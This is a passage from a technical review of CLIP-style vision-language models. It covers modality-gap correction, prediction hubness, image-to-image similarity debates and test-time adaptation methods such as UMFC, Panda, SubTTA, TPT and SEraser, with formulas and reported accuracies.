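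Since g is the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding, −g·t_c is the prompt's similarity to the mean text minus its similarity to the mean image. Linear correction therefore favours prompts that are similar to the average text and unlike the average image, regardless of which image is being classified.

This calculation is approximate because the method then rescales every embedding to length one. In the example, with a gap of 0.82, the shifted prompt embeddings have lengths of 0.88 for the true class and 0.82 for the rival. Rescaling therefore stretches the rival's embedding more, which widens its lead if both scores are positive.

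### Predictions collect on a few classes

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, applied linear correction to a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on ten datasets, using 21 values of α from −0.5 to 0.5. As α increased, the gap shrank steadily, while accuracy rose at first and then fell. At α = 0.5, accuracy averaged 15.1 points lower than without correction. The larger ViT-L/14 lost 10.5 points on average and 22.0 on ImageNet.

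The wrong labels were concentrated in a few classes, which received far more than their share of the predictions. Sato and colleagues call this prediction-level hubness. At the value of α that gave each dataset its lowest accuracy, 33,804 images changed from a correct label to a wrong one, and only 5,238 changed the other way. On average, five classes in each dataset received 67.2% of the new errors. This figure is a little less striking than it looks, because two of the datasets have only ten classes, so five classes would receive half of their new errors even if the errors were spread evenly.

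The term −g·t_c predicts fairly well which classes these are. At α = 0.5, its average rank correlation was 0.74 with the number of predictions a class received, 0.80 with the increase in that number, and 0.78 with the number of new errors that went to the class. The correlation with the increase is the most informative, since a class may already have been a common prediction before the correction.

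Sato and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every class receives the same number of predictions and approaches 1 if one class receives them all. On each of the ten datasets, accuracy tended to be lower at values of α where the Gini coefficient was higher, with an average rank correlation of −0.92. This would be weak evidence on its own, because strong correction might cause both changes separately. But at the same α, datasets with a larger increase in concentration also tended to lose more accuracy. Half of these 20 correlations across datasets were statistically significant, with only ten datasets to compare.

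### Testing the explanation

Sato and colleagues tested whether the class-wise term causes the damage by subtracting it from the scores at α = 0.5. Predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered on most of them. Without the rescaling step, the subtraction would restore the original ranking exactly, so much of this recovery follows from the algebra. The new finding is that the explanation still holds reasonably well after rescaling.

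In another test, they centred the embeddings after the shift. Without centring, accuracy varied by 18.5 points across the 21 values of α on an average dataset. With centring, it varied by at most 0.7 points on any dataset, because centring removes the common shift.

However, centring itself affects some classes more than others, because it subtracts each prompt's similarity to the mean image from that prompt's score. Centring the query in an image search similarly lowers the scores of pictures that are close to queries in general. In classification, this can remove an unwarranted advantage or penalise a class that really is common. When applied to the original model, centring changed accuracy by amounts ranging from −4.2 points on flowers to +4.1 points on satellite photographs.

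Sato and colleagues also tried cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), a scoring rule that penalises prompts that are close to many images. It doubles the ordinary similarity, then subtracts the image's average similarity to its ten nearest prompts and the prompt's average similarity to its ten nearest images. CSLS reduced the average loss at α = 0.5 from 15.1 to 7.4 points. More detailed prompts did not prevent the problem on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories. Strong correction still roughly doubled the Gini coefficient even when they replaced the short prompts with descriptions from a language model.

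They recommend reporting accuracy and the concentration of predictions alongside the size of the gap, and comparing all three with the uncorrected model's values. They set no general threshold for concentration, measured by the Gini coefficient, because a test set with some very large classes should produce concentrated predictions. On one such set, Caltech101, the retraining method CLIP-Refine made predictions slightly more concentrated and more accurate.

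The evidence for a causal mechanism covers only linear correction. For CLIP-Refine and AlignCLIP, which change the encoders through training, Sato and colleagues found only a correlation between concentration and accuracy. They did not test retrieval. The same algebra applies to retrieval from a fixed collection of candidates, but a search returns a ranked list, so a small bias may not do the same damage.

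### Closing the gap without changing the labels

Linear correction would be harmless if g·t_c were the same for every class. Chowers and colleagues prove this in terms of distances. If the gap vector is orthogonal to every difference between prompts, moving the prompts along it changes an image's squared distance to each prompt by the same amount, so the nearest prompt stays the same.

Real gap vectors do not quite meet this condition. Chowers and colleagues therefore calculate the main directions in which the prompts vary, remove those directions from g, and move the prompts along the remaining vector. In their tests, this did not change accuracy on classification or on multiple-choice questions about images.

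The benefit is that the labels become more stable. If noise ε changes a prompt's embedding, its squared distance to the image changes by

$$-2(x-t_c)\cdot\varepsilon+\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

The first term grows with the distance between image and prompt, so the same noise has a larger effect when the gap is wide. Chowers and colleagues added random noise to the text embeddings in one test and stored the embeddings at lower precision in another. In both, closing the gap made images more likely to keep their labels. It also improved accuracy when they reworded the answers to the multiple-choice questions, although rewording does not produce the kind of noise their theorem assumes.

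The method has fewer directions to shift along when there are many classes. The differences between a thousand prompts can span all 512 dimensions of an embedding, which leaves no direction orthogonal to all of them. Chowers and colleagues extend the method to directions that are only roughly orthogonal, but the labels are then no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

### Removing concepts that belong to one modality

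An alternative to moving the means is to find the parts of an embedding that occur only in images or only in texts. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which split embeddings into components, on a million embeddings of web images and captions from LAION. They added a small loss term that rewards using the same components for an image and its caption.

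They then calculated each component's average squared strength in images, E_I, and in texts, E_T, and gave it the score

$$\mu=\frac{E_I}{E_I+E_T}$$

Each component gets a score from 0 (found only in texts) to 1 (found only in images). The method drops components that score below 0.05 or above 0.95 and rebuilds the embedding from the rest. Many of the dropped components had a recognisable meaning, such as badly cropped pictures or the style of news headlines.

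Dhimoïla and colleagues compared this method with centring and with linear correction at α = 0.5, using six models from the CLIP and SigLIP families. They also tested centring followed by adding the same random vector to every embedding. The table shows the average change relative to no correction. Recall is the share of searches in which the right match ranked first among 256 candidates, and both measures run from 0 to 1.

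| Method | Recall on LAION | Recall on COCO | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | +0.010 | +0.004 | +0.020 |
| Concept-based removal | −0.026 | −0.052 | +0.007 |
| Centring plus a random vector | −0.062 | −0.099 | −0.016 |
| Linear correction, α = 0.5 | −0.084 | −0.111 | −0.025 |

Centring and linear correction bring the means equally close, but linear correction did worst on every measure, probably because it leaves a shared vector in all the embeddings. Linear correction at α = 0.5 is the same as centring both sets and then adding m, the midpoint of the two original means, to every embedding. This adds m·t_c to the score of class c, which favours some classes over others. Adding a random vector also favours some classes, which would explain why it lowered accuracy too.

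Centring did not merge the text and image distributions. For one CLIP model, a linear classifier could no longer tell centred texts from centred images, but the distance to the tenth-nearest image embedding still identified the modality with 99% accuracy. After concept-based removal, that accuracy fell to 63% (chance is 50%). Although concept-based removal merged the distributions more fully, it did not produce better searches or more accurate labels than centring.

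Removing the one-modality components may be more useful for queries that combine a picture with a written change, such as a photograph of a red shoe plus "is not red but blue". Removing them from the text embedding before adding it to the image embedding raised recall on a fashion dataset, but only by 0.002 to 0.018.

One weakness of the comparison is that it applied every method to the autoencoders' reconstructions, which lose information. For the smallest CLIP model, the reconstructions kept about 84% of the variation in the embeddings, and ImageNet accuracy was only 35.0% before any correction. The ranking of the methods might differ on the original embeddings.

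### Medical images

Medical datasets are less varied than sets of ordinary photographs, and their embeddings lie closer together. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) measured this closeness by the length of the mean embedding, which is 1 if all embeddings are identical. For CLIP's image embeddings, the length was 0.97 on chest X-rays and 0.69 on a set of everyday photographs.

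The experiments applied linear correction to two general models, CLIP and SigLIP, and two medical ones, BioMedCLIP and MedSigLIP, on four medical and four non-medical datasets. Each example paired an image with a text, such as an X-ray with its report. Classification used a linear classifier trained on the concatenated image and text embeddings, rather than class prompts.

Closing part of the modality gap improved results on all the datasets, but closing it completely sometimes gave slightly worse results than closing it partially, mainly for the medical models on two sets of retina photographs. Restrepo and colleagues suggest that closing the gap completely removes information specific to one modality.

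That explanation is doubtful, because the correction removes no information. Anyone who knows g and α can reverse the shift and the rescaling if the shift is shorter than one. A linear classifier with an adjustable constant can also fully offset the shift itself. The effect must therefore come from rescaling or from the way the classifier trains. Subtracting part of what tightly packed embeddings share and then rescaling them can enlarge their differences, which may make the embeddings easier to learn from. The class-wise term −α g·t_c does not affect these results, so they do not conflict with the accuracy losses in zero-shot classification.

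### Does the gap spoil comparisons between images?

The shift between image and text embeddings cannot by itself cause CLIP's poor results when comparing one image with another, although some researchers have blamed the modality gap for them. Moving every image embedding by the same vector leaves the distances between images unchanged, so only the rescaling afterwards can affect them. CLIP's training also never compares two images directly, which is a more serious concern.

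*Cross the Gap* presents evidence for this concern. Its method searches for a text whose embedding resembles the query image's embedding and uses it as the query. This raised image retrieval scores by an average of two to three points over 15 datasets, even though the new query contained no extra information.

In 2026, Herzog and Wang, in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, challenged both the theory and the evidence. According to the theory, two images can be equally close to the text "cat" and still lie at any distance from each other. But an image has a similarity to every text, not just one. In a space with D dimensions, let the rows of the matrix T be D linearly independent text embeddings, and let s contain an image's similarities to them. Then s = Tx, so

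$$x=T^{-1}s$$

An image's similarities to the texts therefore determine its embedding, and so the similarity between any two images is determined too. This refutes the claim that image-to-image similarities are arbitrary, but they may still be poor. If the text embeddings have almost no component in some direction, two images can differ greatly in that direction and still have nearly the same similarities to the texts.

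The experiments are more persuasive. Herzog and Wang repeated a test from *Cross the Gap* in which a picture of a cat or a dog serves as the query for others of the same animal. CLIP scored 87.1, compared with 99.3 when the query was text, but DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, scored only 81.8 and 84.3. A picture is an ambiguous query, since a cat on a sofa could also be a request for sofas. When Herzog and Wang classified images by their similarity to the average of 16 labelled examples per class, SigLIP reached 82.5% over 11 datasets and DINOv2 78.2%. This shows that training on image-text pairs can produce good image-to-image similarities, but not which training objective is better, because the models had different training data.

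Herzog and Wang also improved retrieval without turning images into texts. They found the directions in which the embeddings of prompts for ImageNet's class names vary most, kept half as many as the embedding has dimensions, and compared images only along those. For ViT-L/14, this raised the average retrieval score from 53.7 to 61.3, compared with 57.0 for the method in *Cross the Gap*. The gain was almost the same for SigLIP (5.6 points) and SigLIP 2 (5.8 points), although SigLIP 2's training includes an objective for images alone. They conclude that the improvement comes from concentrating on the main object, which is usually what the test labels describe.

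In *IsoCLIP*, Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) defend the view that CLIP's image-to-image similarities are flawed. They point to the model's final linear layers, W_I for images and W_T for texts. Image-to-text similarity depends on W_IᵀW_T, through which training pulls an image towards its caption. But image-to-image similarity depends on W_IᵀW_I, which enters the training update only in a term that keeps the embedding's length fixed.

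IsoCLIP breaks the matrix W_IᵀW_T into pairs of image and text directions and measures how strongly the matrix stretches each pair. It keeps the pairs in the middle of the range, where the stretching is fairly even, and discards those at both ends. For ViT-B/16, the average retrieval score rose from 46.3 to 52.8. Skipping the final layer gave 48.4, so that layer seems to cause part of the problem. IsoCLIP makes text-to-image search worse, so a system that also offers text-to-image search would need to keep the original layers as well.

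IsoCLIP also works by discarding directions, so its gains do not settle the dispute. On the 12 datasets that both teams used, ViT-L/14 averaged about 55 at the start in both studies, and rose to 61.5 with IsoCLIP and 62.9 with Herzog and Wang's projection. A better test is a task that does not depend on identifying the main object in an image. When Herzog and Wang searched driving photographs for those with the same weather or time of day, their projection lowered the scores by 2.3 and 1.0 points respectively. This supports their view that the projection selects what is useful for a particular task rather than repairing a general fault. They acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out such a fault and show only that the earlier results are not good evidence for one.

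## Removing the visual style with unlabelled test images

CLIP labels quick drawings much less accurately than photographs, partly because the style of a drawing raises its similarity to prompts such as "squiggle". A user with many unlabelled drawings can average their embeddings to estimate this effect, then subtract it. UMFC (Unsupervised Multi-domain Feature Calibration), which Liang and colleagues published in 2024, does this for images in a mixture of styles, without style labels.

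### The UMFC algorithm

UMFC works on embeddings and updates none of CLIP's weights:

1. Embed the unlabelled images and sort them into K clusters with k-means, which groups each embedding with the nearest of K centres and moves each centre to the mean of its group.
2. Calculate the mean m_k of each cluster and the mean m of all the images.
3. Subtract from each image the mean of its own cluster, and rescale the result to length one.
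4. For each cluster, calculate the shift s_k = m_k − m. Subtract it from every class embedding, rescale to length one, and average the K versions of each class embedding.
5. Give each image the class whose corrected embedding is most similar to it.

For an image x in cluster k and a class c, the corrected embeddings are

$$x'=\frac{x-m_k}{\lVert x-m_k\rVert},\qquad t_c'=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{t_c-s_k}{\lVert t_c-s_k\rVert}$$

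The text correction assumes that a change of style moves image and text embeddings in roughly the same direction. Liang and colleagues used six clusters for the six styles of DomainNet, but average accuracy varied only between 60.7% and 61.8% with three to ten clusters.

The streaming version runs k-means on the first batch of 100 images. It then assigns each new image to the nearest cluster, updates the cluster means and corrects the new batch. One variant stores information from all earlier batches, while the other keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent images. Small batches reduce accuracy only slightly. On DomainNet, average accuracy was 60.2% when images arrived one at a time and 60.9% when they arrived in batches of 100.

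### What the subtraction does to class scores

Before rescaling, the new score of class c for an image in cluster k is

$$(x-m_k)\cdot t_c=x\cdot t_c-m_k\cdot t_c$$

The last term is the average similarity between the cluster's images and the prompt for class c. UMFC therefore lowers the score of every class that the cluster as a whole resembles. Rescaling the image embedding divides all the image's scores by the same number, so it does not change the predicted label.

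Suppose a drawing of a bear scores 0.23 for "bear" and 0.25 for "squiggle". If the drawings in its cluster average 0.18 for "bear" and 0.24 for "squiggle", subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of 0.05 and 0.01, and the label changes to "bear". Linear correction of the modality gap also shifts the class scores, but it adds a preference, unrelated to the images, for prompts that resemble the average text.

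The text correction has a much smaller effect. If the clusters are equally large, the shifts s_k add up to zero, so averaging the K versions of a class embedding without rescaling would restore the original. Rescaling gives slightly more weight to the versions that had a style resembling the class removed, which leaves a small correction.

In an ablation where Liang and colleagues gave UMFC the whole test set at once, the image correction alone raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 60.9%, the text correction alone raised it to 58.1%, and both together raised it to 61.1%. The text correction was meant to counter the preference for words like "squiggle", but on its own it lowered accuracy on quick drawings from 14.2% to 13.9%. The image correction raised it to 19.9%.

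### Results on DomainNet and ImageNet variants

Liang and colleagues compared the streaming version with test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt separately for each image. The table also includes prompt ensembling, which averages the text embeddings of several phrasings for each class and needs no test images. The UMFC column shows the variant that stores earlier information.

| Images | CLIP, one prompt | Prompt ensemble | Prompt tuning | UMFC |
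|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 71.21% | 73.16% | 73.23% | 72.82% |
| Infographics | 49.47% | 54.17% | 52.63% | 55.12% |
| Paintings | 64.61% | 67.02% | 68.00% | 66.82% |
| Quick drawings | 14.23% | 15.86% | 12.79% | 19.92% |
| Photographs | 82.98% | 84.30% | 84.39% | 83.62% |
| Sketches | 64.81% | 67.49% | 66.68% | 66.82% |
| Average | 57.88% | 60.33% | 59.62% | 60.85% |

UMFC took about five minutes, while prompt tuning took more than three hours. But the prompt ensemble achieved over four-fifths of UMFC's average gain and did better than UMFC on four of the six styles. UMFC's clearest advantage is on quick drawings, where it still mislabels four out of five images. The two methods also work together. With cluster means from a separate unlabelled set, UMFC averaged 60.8% with one prompt and 61.7% with the ensemble.

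On three variants of ImageNet, average accuracy was 61.2% for CLIP, 58.2% for prompt tuning and 62.1% for the running-average version of UMFC. The other version of UMFC reached 61.7%. The prompt ensemble alone scored 64.5% on the same images, and adding UMFC with access to the whole test set raised this by 0.7 points to 65.2%.

Prompt tuning's low score may be specific to this test. Liang and colleagues found that prompt tuning lowered accuracy by seven points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 20 methods, found that it raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 74.0% to 76.5%. The two tests used different lists of classes, so their results are not directly comparable.

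UMFC can improve accuracy even when its cluster means come from images in a different style from the test images. Liang and colleagues estimated the means from a single style, using eight images per category. On quick drawings, means from quick drawings raised accuracy from 14.2% to 17.5%, while means from clip art raised it to 16.9%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from subtracting what all image embeddings share. A version with one cluster would test this directly, but Liang and colleagues only compared versions with two or more.

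UMFC also helps larger models. It raised a large OpenCLIP model's average accuracy from 68.3% to 69.4%. Over 80% of that gain came from quick drawings, the hardest style, where accuracy rose from 18.2% to 23.7%.

### When a cluster contains mostly one class

The cluster mean cannot show whether images resemble "bear" because of their style or because they are pictures of bears. Suppose a typical bear image scores 0.27 for "bear" and 0.20 for "dog", and a typical dog image scores the reverse. In a cluster with equal numbers of both, the two prompts have the same average score, so subtracting the mean lowers both scores equally.

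If nine out of ten images show bears, the average scores are 0.263 for "bear" and 0.207 for "dog". Subtracting these averages from a less typical bear's scores of 0.25 and 0.21 leaves −0.013 and 0.003, so its label changes from "bear" to "dog". The same happens to every bear whose "bear" score exceeds its "dog" score by less than 0.056, the difference between the cluster's averages.

Liang and colleagues' balanced test sets largely avoid this problem. Seol, Shin and colleagues tested UMFC on ten other datasets, from aircraft to satellite photographs, in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (September 2026). UMFC raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 66.0%, but on Caltech101, which has some very large classes, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 91.4%, and by a similar amount with a different image encoder. The calculation predicts this failure,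 though one dataset can't establish the cause. On four ImageNet variants, average accuracy rose by only 0.35 points.

Seol and colleagues' own method, DRC, replaces the hard clusters with soft ones. It gives each image a probability of belonging to each cluster, then subtracts the average of the cluster means, weighted by those probabilities. This avoids sudden changes for images near a cluster boundary, but it barely affected accuracy, which averaged 67.0% with soft clusters and 66.9% with hard ones.

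A direct correction for class frequencies helped more. DRC estimates the share of predictions π_c that each class receives, giving more weight to confident predictions, and changes the score to

$$\frac{x\cdot t_c}{\tau}-\log\pi_c$$

At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, this correction lowers a class's score by the equivalent of 0.007 in similarity relative to a class predicted half as often. The correction alone reached an average of 68.4%, and adding the soft clusters raised it only to 68.7%. The gains probably overlap because both steps lower the scores of classes that the model predicts too often.

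The size of these gains is uncertain. The 64.6% baseline matches a figure that Seol and colleagues took from an earlier paper, so it may not include their dataset-specific prompts or their averaging of each image with its mirror image. They also used labelled validation images to choose the number of clusters and the strength of the subtraction.

Correcting the frequencies relies more explicitly on the assumption that classes are balanced. If half the images show bears, a method that pushes all classes towards equal shares will mislabel some of them. DRC also lost accuracy on Caltech101, though less than UMFC did. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (November 2026) adds a second image model to CLIP and also ends with a correction towards equal class frequencies.

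### Panda

Noise, blur and compression can also push CLIP's predictions towards a few classes. To estimate this effect, Deng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Panda*, use scrambled images that keep the damage but no longer show a recognisable object. Their method cuts each of 100 test images into 49 square patches, mixes the patches from the whole batch, and assembles ten new images from them. It then averages the embeddings of the scrambled images to get n, and replaces each original embedding x with

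$$x-\beta n$$

where β sets the strength of the correction. This lowers the score of class c by β n·t_c, so a class loses more if the scrambled images resemble it. Cluster means contain whatever objects are common in the cluster, whereas scrambling is meant to remove the objects before averaging. It may not remove them completely, because a batch of bears would still produce patches of fur.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-class problem. The class signal has a standard deviation of 1, the corruption has a standard deviation of s, and r is the correlation between the corruption and the scrambled-image signal. If all three signals follow normal distributions and the scrambled-image signal is independent of the class, then

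$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{s\sqrt{1-2\beta r+\beta^2}}\right)$$

The best choice is β = r, and the correction helps as long as β is less than 2r. For s = 1, accuracy is 75% without correction. With β = 0.8, it rises to 83% if r is also 0.8, but falls to 73% if r is 0.2. The real method subtracts the same vector from every image in a batch, so it can remove only what the corruption adds to all of them. It therefore works best when the whole batch has the same kind of corruption, as in these tests.

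The tests used CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which contain images from 10, 100 and 1,000 classes with 15 kinds of artificial damage. Used alone, Panda updates no weights. It raised CLIP's average accuracy from 59.0% to 61.6% on CIFAR-10-C, from 31.8% to 33.4% on CIFAR-100-C and from 24.5% to 26.2% on ImageNet-C, and added about 6% to the running time.

Deng and colleagues' main comparison with other methods gives higher figures for Panda of 71.1%, 38.4% and 28.2%. These match their results for Panda combined with Tent, a method that updates the image encoder's normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. Tent alone reached 62.8%, 35.7% and 25.3%, so Panda still contributes a lot to the combination. But on CIFAR-10-C, Panda alone scored below all three other methods in that comparison, which scored between 62.2% and 63.7%.

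The choice of β also makes the results somewhat optimistic. *Panda* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 for each combination of methods and reported the best result, according to its appendix. A user without labels could not choose β this way.

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues confirmed that Panda helps slightly on damaged images, raising accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 26.9%. Average accuracy on four other ImageNet variants, including sketches and artistic renditions, rose from 57.2% to 57.3%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 66.7% to 65.9%. Panda therefore looks useful mainly when a user already knows that the images are damaged.

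### SubTTA

SubTTA changes the directions in which image embeddings vary, whereas UMFC and Panda subtract an average. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) introduced SubTTA in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*. They argue that damage to an image turns its embedding away from the directions that the class prompts use and adds irrelevant detail in other directions.

SubTTA finds the r directions that best capture the class prompts and stores them as the rows of a matrix B_T. A matrix B_I does the same for the images, using a running estimate over batches. The method then measures the angles θ_i between the two sets of directions. For example, two planes that meet along a line and tilt 30 degrees apart have angles of 0 and 30 degrees. One training step updates the image encoder's normalisation layers to reduce

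$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sin^2\theta_i=r-\lVert B_TB_I^\top\rVert_F^2$$

where the last term is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix B_T B_Iᵀ. This compares the two subspaces as a whole, so the strongest image direction, which might record the background, need not match the strongest text direction.

SubTTA then embeds the images again and projects them onto the text directions:

$$x\to B_T^\top B_T\,x$$

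If the retained directions include everything in the class prompts, the projection removes only the parts of the image embedding at right angles to every prompt, so no class score changes. With ten classes, ten directions are enough to include all the prompts. The projection can change a label directly only if it also discards part of the prompts, as it can with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Otherwise it can help only through later training on the projected embeddings.

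That later training is a large part of the full method. In their main results, Zeng and colleagues combine SubTTA with MINT, an existing method that trains the image encoder with a loss based on clusters:

| Method | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.5% | 61.2% | 35.8% |
| Alignment and projection only | 25.9% | 68.9% | 40.1% |
| MINT only | 29.2% | 70.2% | 42.4% |
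| SubTTA with MINT | 32.2% | 76.3% | 44.5% |

On ImageNet-C, alignment and projection raise CLIP's accuracy by 1.4 points and MINT's by 3.0 points. SubTTA with MINT did better on average than the 13 other methods that Zeng and colleagues tested, but they did not test SAR or ETA, which are more stable successors to Tent. In Deng and colleagues' ImageNet-C tests, which started from the same CLIP accuracy, SAR reached 31.8% on its own and 32.4% with Panda. On CIFAR-100-C with a smaller CLIP model, ETA with Panda reached 43.3%, compared with 39.4% for SubTTA.

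SubTTA needs enough images to estimate the main directions, and they should be representative of later images. When Zeng and colleagues used only the current batch instead of a running estimate, alignment and projection no longer improved CLIP on any of the three benchmarks. Without further training, adapting to one image at a time with a memory of recent images gained less than half a point. Zeng and colleagues also reset the model before each new kind of image damage, so these results do not show how well SubTTA works when the damage changes without warning.

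SubTTA improved accuracy much less for changes of visual style than for damaged images. Adding it to three existing methods raised accuracy by an average of 0.56 points across ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A (a set of difficult photographs). On ImageNet-R, adding it to MINT raised accuracy from 74.4% to 75.9%, but adding it to Tent raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

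## Updating prompts or weights during testing

Unlike UMFC, many methods train briefly on the test images. Without labels, they usually adjust the prompt or some of the weights to make the model's predictions more confident. But a background can make CLIP confident in the wrong label, and the training can then strengthen the mistake.

### Test-time prompt tuning

Manli Shu and colleagues introduced test-time prompt tuning (TPT) in 2022. CLIP's text encoder receives each word of "a photo of a" as a vector of 512 numbers. TPT adjusts these four vectors, 2,048 numbers in all, to suit one image at a time. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual settings:

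1. Make 63 randomly cropped copies of the image and add the original, which gives 64 views.
2. Classify each view and calculate the entropy of its class probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c). Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if every class has an equal share.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, about six, and average their probabilities.
4. Change the prompt vectors in one training step that lowers the entropy of this average.
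5. Label the image using the new prompt, then restore the old prompt for the next image.

With w for the prompt vectors and S for the selected views, the objective is

$$w^*=\arg\min_w H(\bar p_w),\qquad \bar p_w(c)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}p_w(c\mid x_i)$$

Suppose the image shows a landbird in front of a lake. The bird is clear in 50 of the 64 views, and CLIP gives "landbird" 70% in each. The other 14 views show mostly water, and CLIP gives "waterbird" 90%. The average over all the views is 57% for "landbird", so the prediction is correct. But TPT keeps only the six views with the lowest entropy. The water views have an entropy of 0.33 and the bird views 0.61, so all six are water views, and the average becomes 90% for "waterbird".

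The training step then pushes further in the same direction. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, derive the exact gradient of this objective. With two classes, it pushes up the lead of "waterbird" in view i in proportion to

$$p_i(1-p_i)\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

where p_i is the probability of "waterbird" in that view and p̄ is the average. The sign depends only on which class the average already favours. Moving from 90% to 95% lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20, whereas the way to the correct label leads through 50%, where entropy is at its maximum of 0.69.

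The same failure occurs on real images. In an example from Song and colleagues, CLIP correctly labelled a petunia with 40% confidence, but after TPT it labelled the flower "garden phlox" with 91% confidence. *The Illusion of Progress?* found that TPT raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten datasets from 5.7 to 11.3 percentage points.

### How much the training step contributes

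Sukumar and Thayasiyam changed one stage of this procedure at a time on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. Selecting confident views accounted for 18.9 points of accuracy and the method of combining them for 2.1, while the training step lowered accuracy by 0.03 points. The gain over ordinary CLIP is smaller than 18.9 points, because the procedure without selection scored only about 41%, below CLIP's usual 48% on the whole picture.

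Huang and colleagues found that increasing test-time prompt tuning (TPT) from one training step to 20 raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. A 2024 method called ZERO skips the training. It makes several altered copies of the image and takes a vote among the model's most confident predictions. ZERO scored 56.1% on ImageNet-A, where one-step TPT scored 52.1%.

Selecting views by confidence does little to correct the average's mistakes. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that, over all images, a correct view had lower entropy than an incorrect one about 79% of the time. For images that the average got wrong although at least one view was right, the figure was 50.3%, no better than chance. Confident views gave the right label for 20.2% of these images, random views for 17.2%, and views chosen with knowledge of the answer for 84.0%. The 84.0% is a generous upper limit, since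 one of 64 crops may be right by luck.

Ranking views partly by how much of the picture each crop contains raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%. However, this method has two settings that the entropy rule does not, and they were chosen using labelled images.

### Retrieving confident past examples

D2TPT, Song and colleagues' repair, compares each new image with earlier ones. For each class, it stores up to three past images that CLIP assigned to that class with the lowest entropy. If k_c is the mean embedding of the images stored for class c, the method adds

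$$\lambda\exp\big(-\gamma(1-x\cdot k_c)\big)$$

to that class's score, where λ and γ set the strength and sharpness of the correction. It then lowers the entropy of the corrected predictions. Two further loss terms give more weight to views that resemble the others and keep the adjusted image and text embeddings consistent with the originals.

On four ImageNet variants, D2TPT averaged 65.3%, compared with 60.8% for TPT. On ten other datasets, the averages were 68.9% and 65.1%. Much of this improvement comes from using class descriptions written by GPT-4 and adjusting the embeddings directly. A version with only these changes reached 64.6% on the ImageNet variants and 67.1% on the other datasets. Retrieval added 0.3 and 1.2 points, and the other loss terms added the rest.

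The method stores CLIP's most confident predictions as labels. If water in a picture regularly leads CLIP to classify a landbird as a waterbird with high confidence, such pictures can enter the store and support the same mistake later. Retrieval is more likely to correct isolated errors than a bias that many images share.

### Making the background uninformative

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Feature Eraser*, call reliance on backgrounds a "decision shortcut". In their example, CLIP labels a spider on a beach "crab" with 83% confidence. CLIP's accuracy on images of spiders on beaches was 42%, but it rose to about 90% when the researchers removed the background.

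Their method, SEraser, trains the prompt to make CLIP uncertain about the background. For an image x_e that shows only what the model should ignore, it minimises

$$L_e=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_e)\,\|\,u\big)=\log K-H\big(p(\cdot\mid x_e)\big)$$

where u gives all K classes the same probability. This raises entropy where TPT would lower it. If a strip of beach gives "crab" 90%, the loss is 0.37, and it reaches zero only when "crab" and "spider" are equally likely. In the additive picture of embeddings, the beach remains in the image embedding, but the two class prompts no longer differ along its direction.

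In the tests below, the Segment Anything model separated the animal from its background, and SEraser also lowered the entropy of predictions for the animal. Ma and colleagues used AI to generate the camel, deer, spider and crab pictures, deliberately putting the animals in misleading surroundings. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32.

| Method | Waterbirds | Camels and deer | Spiders and crabs |
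|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.0% | 66.4% | 42.0% |
| TPT | 34.4% | 55.3% | 72.5% |
| Masking the background | 51.5% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| SEraser | 65.3% | 91.6% | 94.7% |
| BiPrompt | 66.6% | 92.8% | 95.4% |

TPT made two of the three biases worse, as expected from the landbird example, but helped with spiders and crabs. On the generated pictures, masking the background alone achieved most of SEraser's gain, but the training made a larger difference on Waterbirds. With ViT-L/14, SEraser raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 32.9% to 58.9%, still far below the 83.6% that Rubinstein and colleagues obtained with species names in the prompts.

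SEraser can also work without segmentation by treating the four corners of the image as background. This raised accuracy from 12.1% to 26.2% on selected difficult classes from a bird species dataset.

*BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026) combines this idea with a change to the class prompts. It divides the image into foreground and background using an attention map, which estimates which parts of the image most affected the prediction. Training is meant to make the prediction for the whole image agree with the foreground prediction and differ from the background prediction. But the loss as printed has the opposite sign for the background part, so minimising it would make the background and whole-image predictions more alike.

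An attention map can also misidentify the foreground. Ma and colleagues' map for the spider highlighted the beach because CLIP had relied on it. The tests in the table do not show whether BiPrompt has this problem, because Gupta and colleagues used Segment Anything there too.

The change to the prompts moves every class embedding towards their mean t̄, by an amount that training sets through α:

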